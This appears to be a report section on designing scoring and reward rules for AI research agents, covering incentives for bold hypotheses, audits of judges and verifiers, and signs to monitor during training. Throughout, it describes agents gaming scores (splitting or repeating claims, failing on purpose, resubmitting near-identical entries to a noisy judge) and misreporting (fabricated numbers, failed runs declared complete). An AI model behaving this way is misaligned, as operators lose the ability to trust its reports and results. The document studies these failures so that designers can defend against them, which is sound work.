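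### Why rewarding results makes scientists cautious

*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses a mathematical model to explain why scientists don't simply agree to reward risk. Each researcher in the model chooses how much risk to take and how hard to work, and only effort is unpleasant. Other scientists see only the outcome, so when a project finds nothing, they can't tell whether a bold idea failed or the researcher hardly tried.

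In their main numerical example, a project produces something publishable with probability e(1 − r), and a publishable result has an average value of r. The average value to science is therefore

e × r × (1 − r),

which is highest, at 0.25, when researchers work as hard as they can and take a risk of one half.

Nobody would work if every researcher received the same pay regardless of results. Paying the same amount for every publication, as a plain count does, would get researchers to work, but they would choose r = 0, where results are certain and worthless. The community therefore has to pay more for valuable results than for minor ones. Even at the best level of risk, though, half of all hard-working researchers would have no results to show, and people dislike risking their livelihoods. The scheme that suits researchers best has more even pay, less risk and less effort, and it produces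 0.203, about 19% below the maximum.

A planner who cared mainly about output could reach 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries far more, but this would make researchers worse off. The conflict would also disappear if everyone could see how hard researchers work. The community could then reward all hard-working researchers equally, and they would have no reason to avoid risk, even if nobody could observe how much risk they took.

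Gross and Bergstrom prove that the community's scheme reduces risk-taking when effort affects only the chance of a publishable result. They give a numerical example, but no proof, for the more realistic case where effort also affects the result's quality. They also assume that all researchers are alike and each attempts a single project.

### How far the argument applies to agents

An agent has no livelihood to protect, so if training makes it seek the highest average score, it will accept an 80% chance of scoring nothing when the score for success is high enough. In the example above, such an agent would choose full effort and a risk of one half if each result were scored according to its value. Whoever designs an agent's score can therefore use the planner's solution, which is hard on people, provided that someone can measure value.

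An agent's effort is also easier to observe. Gross and Bergstrom exclude space exploration and high-energy physics from their model because the work of such large teams is visible. An operator can similarly see an agent's work through its logs and computing bills. For example, Kirgis and colleagues could see how early their two agents gave up on their most ambitious targets.

Rewarding computing time wouldn't ensure diligence, because an agent could run pointless calculations. A designer can see from the logs that an agent ran a regression, but it may take an expert to notice that the agent used the wrong control group. Although an agent doesn't find work unpleasant, checking one test still uses computing that is then unavailable for another.

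The trade-off is therefore weaker for agents. A designer can reduce it further by checking the agent's diligence directly. For example, the operator could add an artificial effect of known size to a copy of the data and see whether the agent's analysis detects it. If it does, a null result on the real data is more likely to mean that the hypothesis is wrong.

### Paying for a test before anyone knows the result

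Registered reports, described in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022), apply this idea to research by humans. Researchers submit their question, methods and planned analysis before they do the study. If reviewers approve the plan, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. After the study, reviewers check only that the researchers followed the plan and that the evidence supports their conclusions.

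Registered reports contain far more null results than other papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens checked whether the first hypothesis in each psychology paper they sampled was supported. It was supported in 96% of ordinary papers and 44% of registered reports, according to O'Mahony's summary in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023). *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* gives the sample sizes as 152 ordinary papers and 71 registered reports.

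Only three of the journals in that comparison published both kinds of paper, so some of the gap could reflect differences between journals. O'Mahony matched each registered report with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, and counted every hypothesis instead of only the first. On average, registered reports at least partly supported 46% of their hypotheses, compared with 78% for ordinary papers. This gap is smaller but still large, though the people classifying the results knew which kind of paper they were reading.

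The difference could have at least three causes. Researchers who know that a journal will publish a null result have less reason to hide it. Researchers may save their riskier hypotheses for this format. The format may also attract researchers who are more careful in all their work. Only the second cause would mean that guaranteed publication encourages bolder research, and these comparisons can't separate it from the others.

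One case suggests that honest reporting alone can create a large gap between the rates of significant results in registered reports and ordinary papers, even when their hypotheses are equally risky. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* published both kinds of paper for 17 years from 1976. *Registered reports*, a study of the journal's papers, found significant results in 8.4% of the tests in registered reports and 28.4% of those in the other papers. If psychic powers don't exist, no hypothesis about them is more likely to succeed than another, and about 5% of tests should be significant by chance. Only the rate in the registered reports is consistent with that figure.

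Registered reports also show little sign of containing more original ideas. Chambers and Tzavella describe a study in which 353 scientists rated papers of both kinds. The registered reports scored higher for rigour, but the difference in novelty and creativity was too small to distinguish from chance. A designer can therefore expect that rewarding approved tests will get null results reported, but has no good evidence that it will lead to bolder hypotheses.

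The need for approval may discourage bold ideas. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* cites an experiment that randomly assigned research proposals to evaluators and found that highly novel proposals received lower scores. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) describes how Mario Capecchi applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1980 with three projects. The reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. He put most of his effort into it anyway and shared a Nobel prize for the work in 2007. One success doesn't show that reviewers are usually wrong, but it shows why they should judge whether a test would be informative rather than whether they expect it to succeed.

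An agent could exploit payment for approved tests in several ways:

- It could propose hopeless tests, such as whether the effect of naps depends on the month in which a person was born. The reviewer should refuse any test whose result would change nobody's mind, whichever way it came out.
- It could run the analysis first and then propose the test as if the result were unknown. The operator can prevent this by withholding the relevant data until after approval.
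- It could use too small a sample to detect a real effect. The plan should state the smallest effect that matters and show that the test could find it.
- It could divide one test into five and collect five fees, so the units need to be fixed here too.

### Combining a fee with a bonus

A designer can combine a fee with a bonus, since a fee alone gives an agent no reason to care whether a test succeeds, and a bonus alone has to be very large. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 50 units of budget cover either one bold hypothesis with a 20% chance of passing or 50 descriptive claims that each have a 95% chance and together earn 47.5 points on average.

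Suppose that only bold tests qualify for a fee, F, which the agent receives for carrying out an approved test, and that it also receives a bonus, B, if the verifier confirms the hypothesis. The bold test competes with the descriptive claims when

F + 0.2 × B = 47.5, so B = 5 × (47.5 − F).

The table also shows what an agent would earn from a hopeless test with a 1% chance of success, and how much it would gain from careful work if carelessness reduced the chance of confirming the bold hypothesis from 20% to 5%.

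| Fee | Bonus needed | Average from a hopeless test | Gain from careful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 237.5 | 2.4 | 35.6 |
| 25 | 112.5 | 26.1 | 16.9 |
| 40 | 37.5 | 40.4 | 5.6 |
| 47.5 | 0 | 47.5 | 0 |

The last two columns show the conflict that Gross and Bergstrom describe. As the fee rises, hopeless tests become more attractive and careful work becomes less rewarding. A fee of 25 with a bonus slightly above 112.5 is a reasonable compromise in this example, because a hopeless test still earns much less than descriptive claims. The fee can be higher if the reviewer is good at rejecting hopeless tests and the operator can check how carefully the agent worked.

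If descriptive claims also earned the same fee per unit of budget, both kinds of work would gain equally, and the bonus needed would return to 237.5 points. If both used the same budget, a bonus of 4.75 points would be enough without any fee.

The fee should also depend on what the agent spends on the approved test. Suppose the agent receives a fixed fee of 40 points, then spends 25 units on a careless test and the other 25 on descriptive claims. With a bonus of 37.5 and a 5% chance of success, it would earn 65.6 points, compared with 47.5 for doing the test properly. A fee of 0.8 points per unit spent on the test would reduce the careless agent's total to 45.6.

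All these figures assume that training responds to the average score. But the formula described earlier divides each report's lead by the spread of scores in its group, which can make an agent avoid risk however large the bonus is. For example, a group might contain two safe reports that always score 1 and two bold reports that each have a 20% chance of a very high score and otherwise score 0.

In 64% of groups, both bold reports fail and each gets an advantage of −1. In 32%, one succeeds, but the division keeps their average advantage to at most 0.58. In the remaining 4%, both succeed and each gets an advantage of 1. Across all groups, a bold report's advantage averages about −0.42 at best, so training discourages the agent from bold work.

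A fee doesn't change this unless a failed test earns at least as much as safe work. Larger groups help because they are more likely to contain at least one success. In a group of 16 reports, half of them bold, a large enough bonus does favour the bold ones. The designer can also remove the division, as He and colleagues did.

### Allowing early failure

Another way to encourage risk is to judge researchers less often and forgive their early failures. Azoulay and colleagues compared two American funders of biomedical research, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). A typical NIH grant lasted about three years, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after a failure. HHMI chose people instead of projects, usually for five years, and let them change direction. At the first review, its panels cared more about whether researchers had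 started risky new work than about what they had achieved. If HHMI did not renew a researcher's funding, it still provided two more years of support.

The study compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied mainly on NIH grants. After adjusting for earlier achievements, Azoulay and colleagues estimated that HHMI appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, papers in the most-cited 5% by 55%, and papers in the most-cited 1% by about 96%.

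HHMI scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. This suggests that HHMI did more than pick better scientists, who would be expected to fail less often. The subjects of HHMI scientists' papers also changed more.

This evidence is still weaker than an experiment's would be, because HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its panels may have been good at spotting people who were about to try something new. Its scientists also had more money than those funded by the NIH, and they published no more papers per dollar. HHMI provided long funding, freedom and detailed advice together, so the study doesn't show which of them mattered.

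The equivalent for an agent is to score a whole research programme instead of each report, and to let the agent drop a failing line of work without losing its remaining budget. The scoring period has to be long, since the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only four or five years after appointment. More time may not be enough, though, because the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues gave up with days left.

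An agent could exploit a long period without review by doing little, or by saving easy findings for the end. HHMI was stricter at the second review, when it ended 28% of the remaining appointments compared with 15.5% at the first, and researchers with more highly cited papers were more likely to stay. A designer could likewise ignore failures at the first checkpoint and count only the best few results at the last one. But reinforcement learning needs many scores, and a month-long programme produces only one.

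### Giving more credit for difficult problems

Researchers competing for the same credit may neglect hard problems, even when the credit for each problem exactly matches its worth. *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, by Kleinberg and Oren, models researchers who choose among projects that differ in importance and difficulty, and who share the credit with others who succeed at the same project. It shows that giving some questions more credit than they deserve can make the community more productive. *The Authorship Dilemma* (2012) summarises the result as meaning that communities may have to over-reward their key challenges to get them solved.

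In an invented example, two agents can each attempt an easy problem worth 10 points, with a 90% chance of success, or a hard one worth 20, with a 20% chance. If both choose the easy problem and split the points when both succeed, each can expect 4.95 points, and the total expected value of their work is 9.9. If one switches to the hard problem, the total rises to 13, but that agent can expect only 4 points, so neither switches. If the designer awards 25 points for the hard problem instead of 20, an agent that switches can expect 5, so one of them has a reason to switch.

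An operator who controls both agents can assign them to different problems, so it doesn't need this. The result matters more when agents with different owners compete, as they might for a public prize.

*The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) used a computer model of competing laboratories and found that larger rewards for successful risky work made risk-taking more likely to spread. It also raises the question of how to identify which work was risky. After a success, people may forget how unlikely it seemed.

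An agent could exploit the same uncertainty by choosing problems that look harder than they are. If the designer measured difficulty by how often the agent failed, the agent could learn to fail on purpose before succeeding. A safer measure is how often a separate, unchanging agent with the same budget solves the problem. That works for problems with an answer key, but for a new hypothesis the designer needs probability estimates from specialists or a reference model.

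### Reserving part of the budget

The operator can also require the agent to spend a fixed share of its budget, such as a fifth, on hypotheses that a reference model gives less than a 30% chance. The agent can't move that share to safe claims, so the operator doesn't have to work out exactly how large a bonus would make bold work attractive.

Franzoni, Stephan and Veugelers argue that pressure for quick results and the widespread use of publication statistics make the research system avoid risk. Gross and Bergstrom report that funders' special calls for risky proposals have had "middling success". They point out that many of these funders also ask applicants what their earlier grants produced, which discourages risk. An operator would make the same mistake by reserving budget for bold work and then keeping whichever version of the agent had the most verified claims.

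An agent could exploit a reserved budget by presenting a safe hypothesis as an unlikely one, so it should have no say in the probabilities. It could also use the reserved units carelessly because it can't use them for anything else. The designer therefore still needs a bonus for success and some check on diligence. Results over many runs can reveal both problems. If hypotheses given a 20% chance pass most of the time, they were probably safe. If 20 unrelated ones all fail, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the estimates were right, they were probably hopeless or badly tested.

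The size of the reserve is a matter of judgement. In *Can scientific productivity be optimized?*, Curry notes that many people assume scientists who take greater risks make more important discoveries, but is not sure this is true. A small reserve limits the loss if the assumption is wrong.

### Scoring the final outcome

Some research programmes have a result that the operator can measure directly. If the aim of the nap study were to predict evening blood pressure, the operator could score the agent's final model on patients whose data it had never seen. Individual claims would earn no points, so splitting findings or adding trivial ones would not raise the score. A failed test would only use up some of the budget, and it could still help if it stopped the agent from pursuing a wrong idea.

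This removes the penalty for failure along the way, but the whole programme could still fail. If every attempt at a hard goal scores zero, the agent can't learn from the scores. The designer could give credit for intermediate steps, but then the agent could collect that credit without getting closer to the goal.

An agent could also raise its score without learning anything about naps. If it can submit many models and see each score, it can adjust them until one happens to fit the test patients. The operator should allow few submissions and hold back a second group of patients for the final score. Even then, the best predictor may be a model that relies on age and weight and ignores sleep. The operator can't learn from a prediction score whether apnoea explains the link between naps and blood pressure, so someone still has to judge claims like that.

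## Testing a scoring rule before and during use

A prediction score needs no judge, but most other scoring rules need one to divide, rate or verify claims. A weakness in any of those steps may go unnoticed until an agent learns to exploit it during training. Designers can find many weaknesses earlier by altering reports of known quality and checking that the score rises or falls as it should.

### Altering a report and watching the score

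The procedure has three steps:

1. Score a few dozen reports, then score them again unchanged. The difference shows how much scores move by chance.
2. Make one alteration at a time and put the altered report through the whole process, including claim extraction.
3. Compare the average change with the change from rescoring.

| Alteration | Example from the nap study | How a sound score should move |
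|---|---|---|
| Split a claim | Report the link separately for men and women | No change |
| Repeat a claim | State the link again in other words | No change |
| Add trivial truths | Add that blood pressure rises with age | No change |
| Weaken a supported claim | Change "six points higher" to "higher" | Down |
| Weaken an unsupported claim | Change "naps raise blood pressure" to "naps are associated with higher blood pressure" | Up |
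| Replace a bold test with safe ones of equal cost | Run 50 correlations instead of testing apnoea | Down, on average |
| Delete the main finding | Remove the link between naps and blood pressure | Down |

The other tests are needed because a rule that gave every report the same score would pass the first three. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates a similar mix of tests for models used as judges. It rewrites an answer so that it no longer meets the criteria, which should reverse the verdict. It also tests changes to only the formatting, wording or length, which should leave the verdict the same.

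To test how a scoring rule affects the choice between bold and safe work, the designer has to average the score over success and failure, because the agent chooses before it knows the result. Editing a finished report can't test this choice, since a report in which the bold test succeeded will usually score higher.

### An audit of a best-five score

Suppose a designer counts only an agent's five most valuable claims, so that a long list of minor ones earns nothing extra. A report containing eight claims with values of 5, 4, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 would score 5 + 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 17.

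The agent now splits its top claim into halves. If the judge rates each half 2.5, the best five are 4, 3, 3, 2.5 and 2.5, and the score falls to 15. If the judge rates each half 4, the best five are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and the score rises to 18.

The two halves replace the claim worth 5 and push out the one worth 2. With a rating of h for each half, the split therefore pays when

2h > 5 + 2, so h > 3.5.

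This split gains the agent nothing only if each half scores 3.5 or less. With whole-number scores, the judge has to score each half two points below the top claim, which it may not do if it sees each half alone and both sound important. The limit is slightly lower for finer splits. If the agent divides the top claim into four, it benefits when each part scores more than 3.25.

Rating errors make the rule less safe. Suppose each half deserves a 3, and the judge's errors are independent, normally distributed and 0.6 points in size on average, as in the earlier example. Together, the halves will then get more than 7 points about one time in six, or one time in four if the judge makes the same error on both.

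The next table applies other alterations to the same report.

| Alteration | Plain count | Best five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 17 |
| Split the top claim into halves rated 4 | 9 | 18 |
| Repeat the top claim, without merging duplicates | 9 | 20 |
| Repeat the top claim, with merging | 8 | 17 |
| Add ten trivial claims rated 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Weaken the supported top claim from 5 to 3 | 8 | 15 |

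The best-five score handles trivial and weakened claims correctly, but repetition still pays unless the designer merges duplicates.

For the last test, suppose the top claim came from a bold test with a 20% chance of success. Without that claim, the report would score 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 13, so the agent's expected score before the test is 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 13 = 13.8. Spending the same budget on 50 safe claims rated 1 would leave the score at 13, so the bold test is the better choice. But if the judge rates even one safe claim 2 by mistake, the safe work scores 14 and beats the bold test. Such an error is very likely among 50 claims. The designer could respond by giving no points to claims rated below 3, or by widening the gap between high and low values.

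### How existing judges respond to altered text

Designers often choose a judging model because it agrees with human ratings, but such a model can still reward changes that add no information. *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of scoring peer reviews, summaries and answers against reference texts. Language models used as judges agreed best with people, but the four judges gave significantly higher scores in 18 to 26 of 30 tests after alterations that added no information. These alterations included adding filler sentences, rewording the text, and making its claims more cautious or more extreme.

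Another method had no such failures. It breaks the reference text into statements, has a model check whether the candidate text supports each one, and subtracts the support found for statements from an unrelated reference. Generic sentences gain nothing because they fit both references equally well. The improvement came from the method, since the same model was one of the four judges and failed 20 of the 30 tests when it gave scores directly. However, the method agreed less well with people, and it needs a reference text, which a new finding doesn't have.

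*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a checklist for financial research reports. Deleting the passages that answered one question lowered the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judging model and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. The study also added irrelevant text to 30 reports, making them 40% longer. When the first judge rescored the unchanged reports, their scores fell by 2.5 points out of 100, and the padded reports scored 1.1 points higher than these rescored reports. Without the rescoring, padding would have appeared to lower the score.

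With 30 reports, Wang and colleagues could not distinguish the 1.1 points from chance and could rule out only effects larger than about three points. Detecting an effect half that size would take roughly four times as many reports. They also took their padding from unrelated research, whereas an agent would add trivial claims about the report's own subject, which would be a harder test.

Judges can also fail to notice when a report gains or loses a relevant fact, and an agent then has little reason to find that fact. *Super Research* (2026) removed one to three key facts from reports or added one to three relevant ones. A language model's score moved in the right direction in only 15–22% of cases, compared with 57–80% for a method based on a graph of the report's content.

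A designer should also combine alterations. *Core* made about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies false, then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough padding, the damaged biographies scored higher than the originals on FactScore. They never scored higher after the filter removed the padding.

All these tests use alterations designed in advance, but an agent in training may find others. Xu and colleagues recommend adding an adversary that searches for ways to raise the score. A designer could give an agent a finished report and the scoring process, forbid new analyses, and reward it for any increase in the score. Every increase it finds reveals a weakness in the rule, unless the increase came from correcting a claim that went beyond its evidence.

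### Testing the verifier

The alteration tests assume that the verifier can tell which claims are supported. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on papers by nine AI research agents that had each attempted 15 open problems in the physical and computational sciences. The benchmark's official judge, a language model, assessed whether each paper matched the underlying work. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed its integrity check.

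The researchers labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. Of the 53 results without proper support, 47 appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. For example, one agent reported a standard deviation as an average error. A verifier that only looks for a number somewhere in the files will accept nearly all such mistakes.

They therefore built a stricter checker. It finds each occurrence of the number in the result files and compares the surrounding words with those around the number in the paper. It then repeats the comparison with slightly altered numbers, such as 0.4585 instead of 0.4583, and certifies the original only if it matches better than all of them. Of the 85 labelled results it certified, 78 were correct.

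A designer can test any verifier with altered numbers, without labelling claims by hand. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this with altered numbers that the checker had not used for comparison. Searching for the number anywhere in the files accepted 88% of them, while the strict checker accepted 1.3%.

The strict checker certified 76% of the numbers from OpenAI's astra-6 agent, 63% from OpenAI's sol-5.6, and only 14% from Anthropic's opus-5.5. Yet the official judge gave opus-5.5 and sol-5.6 almost the same integrity score on the papers checked, 92.9 and 92.4 out of 100. The judge looked at only a few headline numbers per paper, which opus-5.5 usually reported correctly. Many of opus-5.5's other numbers were in sentences crowded with figures, or the agent had calculated them while writing and not saved them.

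The table shows roughly what a plain count of certified numbers would give. The count per paper is the product of the two columns before it. The first row covers only four papers.

| Agent | Numbers per paper | Share certified | Certified numbers per paper | Papers passing the integrity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| astra-6 | 28 | 76% | 21 | 11 of 15 |
| sol-5.6 | 104 | 63% | 65 | 6 of 15 |
| opus-5.5 | 151 | 14% | 21 | 4 of 15 |
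| opus-5 | 236 | 12% | 27 | 0 of 15 |

Opus-5 would rank above astra-6 by this count because it wrote eight times as many numbers per paper. The count is the product of three quantities: how many numbers the agent writes, the share of them that someone could trace to the right result, and the share of those traceable numbers that the checker recognises. Only the second reflects the report's accuracy, and none of them measures whether the results are worth having.

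The third quantity probably differs between agents. The checker certified about half of the traceable labelled results, and the researchers found no difference between sol-5.6 and the other agents combined. But it certified 76% of all astra-6's numbers, so it must have recognised more than half of that agent's traceable ones. An agent could therefore raise its count by labelling its result files clearly and putting one number in each sentence. Those habits help readers but produce no new findings. The designer can require every agent to insert numbers directly from labelled result files, and then score the findings separately.

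A missing certificate also doesn't mean a number is wrong. In the two labelled samples, an estimated 57% and 72% of the results that the checker did not certify were traceable, so a penalty for uncertified claims would mostly fall on traceable ones. A language model given the same evidence recognised 95% of the traceable results, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 that came from the wrong source. When both methods accepted a result, they were right in 51 of 52 cases. A designer can use the checker to certify claims and the model to decide which of the remaining claims people should review first.

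The choice of verifier can greatly change the results. A second judge, using a different model and different software, passed 12 of 30 papers on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6.

### What a verified claim can hide

Running the code catches mismatches that reading the files alone misses. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) describes a coding agent that extracts the numerical results and figure labels from a paper, compares them with the code, and runs the code where necessary. Of 6,978 claims from 144 AI-generated papers, the agent verified 50%, judged 21.2% to be fabricated and could not decide on the rest. "Fabricated" here covers any mismatch between the paper and its data, code or results, including mistakes.

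Most of the mismatches were in the experiments. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, but its code set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise. A verifier that re-ran this code without reading it would confirm the claim.

Results from different sources again show that a count of verified claims is a poor measure of quality. FabScore verified 97.9% of the claims in a sample of papers from *FARS*, or about 44 per paper, the most of any source. Yet volunteer reviewers had rated that system's papers poorly. Among papers submitted to a conference for AI authors, FabScore verified 19.8% of claims in accepted papers and 30.0% in rejected ones. The accepted papers were less likely to contain a fabrication, but they had many more claims that FabScore could not check.

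Six AI researchers reviewed the fabrications FabScore found in 30 papers and confirmed 142 of 144. They did not review the claims it had verified, which are the ones that would earn points. When a different coding agent checked the same papers, it raised more false alarms but also found 270 fabrications that the reviewers confirmed. Some of the difference may come from how the two agents divided the text into claims, but the first agent probably missed many fabrications, and the rate of 21.2% is probably too low. Before relying on a verifier, a designer should have people check a random sample of both the claims it accepts and those it rejects.

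### Signs to watch in operation

Once a rule is in use, reading the agents' logs is a less reliable safeguard than it sounds. The post *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, by Arcadia Impact's alignment team, describes runs in which four to six Claude agents worked on a research task for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred findings. A leaderboard ranked the agents by their scores on a hidden test.

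In one run, an agent decided that differences between the top scores were mostly noise, and it made more than ten near-identical submissions in a row to get a lucky one. The scores still rose steadily, and a researcher who knew the task well reported after the run that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team discovered the agent's strategy by copying its conversation partway through the run and asking the copy about its goal. The copy replied that it would have stopped much earlier if the contest had not counted each agent's best score.

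In another run, a language model judge scored the same blog post 5.75 one time and 3.0 another. The agents began resubmitting identical text, and resumed doing so after the team asked them to try something new. An operator can remove the incentive to resubmit by scoring identical submissions only once, or by rescoring the highest-scoring submissions with a fresh judge before counting them.

Researchers can also be too pessimistic about a run. The Arcadia team's researcher had dismissed a repeat of the second run, but asking the same questions about it revealed periods of real work. The team suspects that people who already have an impression of a run ask their AI tools to look for what they expect. Numbers chosen in advance are less open to this bias, so the operator should record the following four before introducing the rule, then watch for changes.

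| Sign | How to measure it | What a change may mean | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims per experiment | Divide the number of claims by the number of separate experiments in the logs | A rise suggests splitting | Experiments have become richer |
| Shared evidence | Find the share of claims that depend on the same result as another claim | A rise suggests splitting or repetition | One result answers several questions |
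| Already known | Find the share of claims with a reference probability above 0.9 | A rise suggests trivial claims | The agent is checking its methods on known results |
| Failed hypotheses | Find the share of tested hypotheses that failed | A fall suggests safer questions or hidden failures | The agent's judgement has improved |

If an agent splits its experiments as well as its claims, the first number can stay the same, so the operator should also track the average cost of an experiment. None of the four numbers should become part of the reward, because the agent would then learn to change the number without changing the behaviour it measures.

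The operator should use the logs to count failed hypotheses, because agents' own reports are unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which 641 of 849 failed runs ended with a message that the work was complete.

There is no correct failure rate, but a rate near zero is suspicious because the agent may be choosing easy tests. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites a review that found a similar problem in 82 articles on using machine learning to solve equations for fluids. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat standard methods, but 79% of those claims relied on weak comparisons.

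Reference probabilities help explain a change in how often an agent's hypotheses fail. Suppose a fixed model gives the hypotheses an average 40% chance of success, so about 60 in 100 should fail. If the average later rises to 80% and only 20 in 100 fail, the agent has moved to safer questions. If the average stays at 40% but only 20 in 100 fail, the agent may judge hypotheses better than the reference model, may be leaving failures out of its logs, or may have found a weakness in the verifier. Repeating some of the successful tests on new data would help distinguish these explanations.

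A high failure rate can mean that an agent is reporting honestly. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents dropped their more marketable claims and reported negative results instead, although seven of 11 people had expected them to select favourable results. Those agents were not rewarded per claim. If negative results become rarer after an operator starts rewarding agents per claim, the reward is a likely cause.
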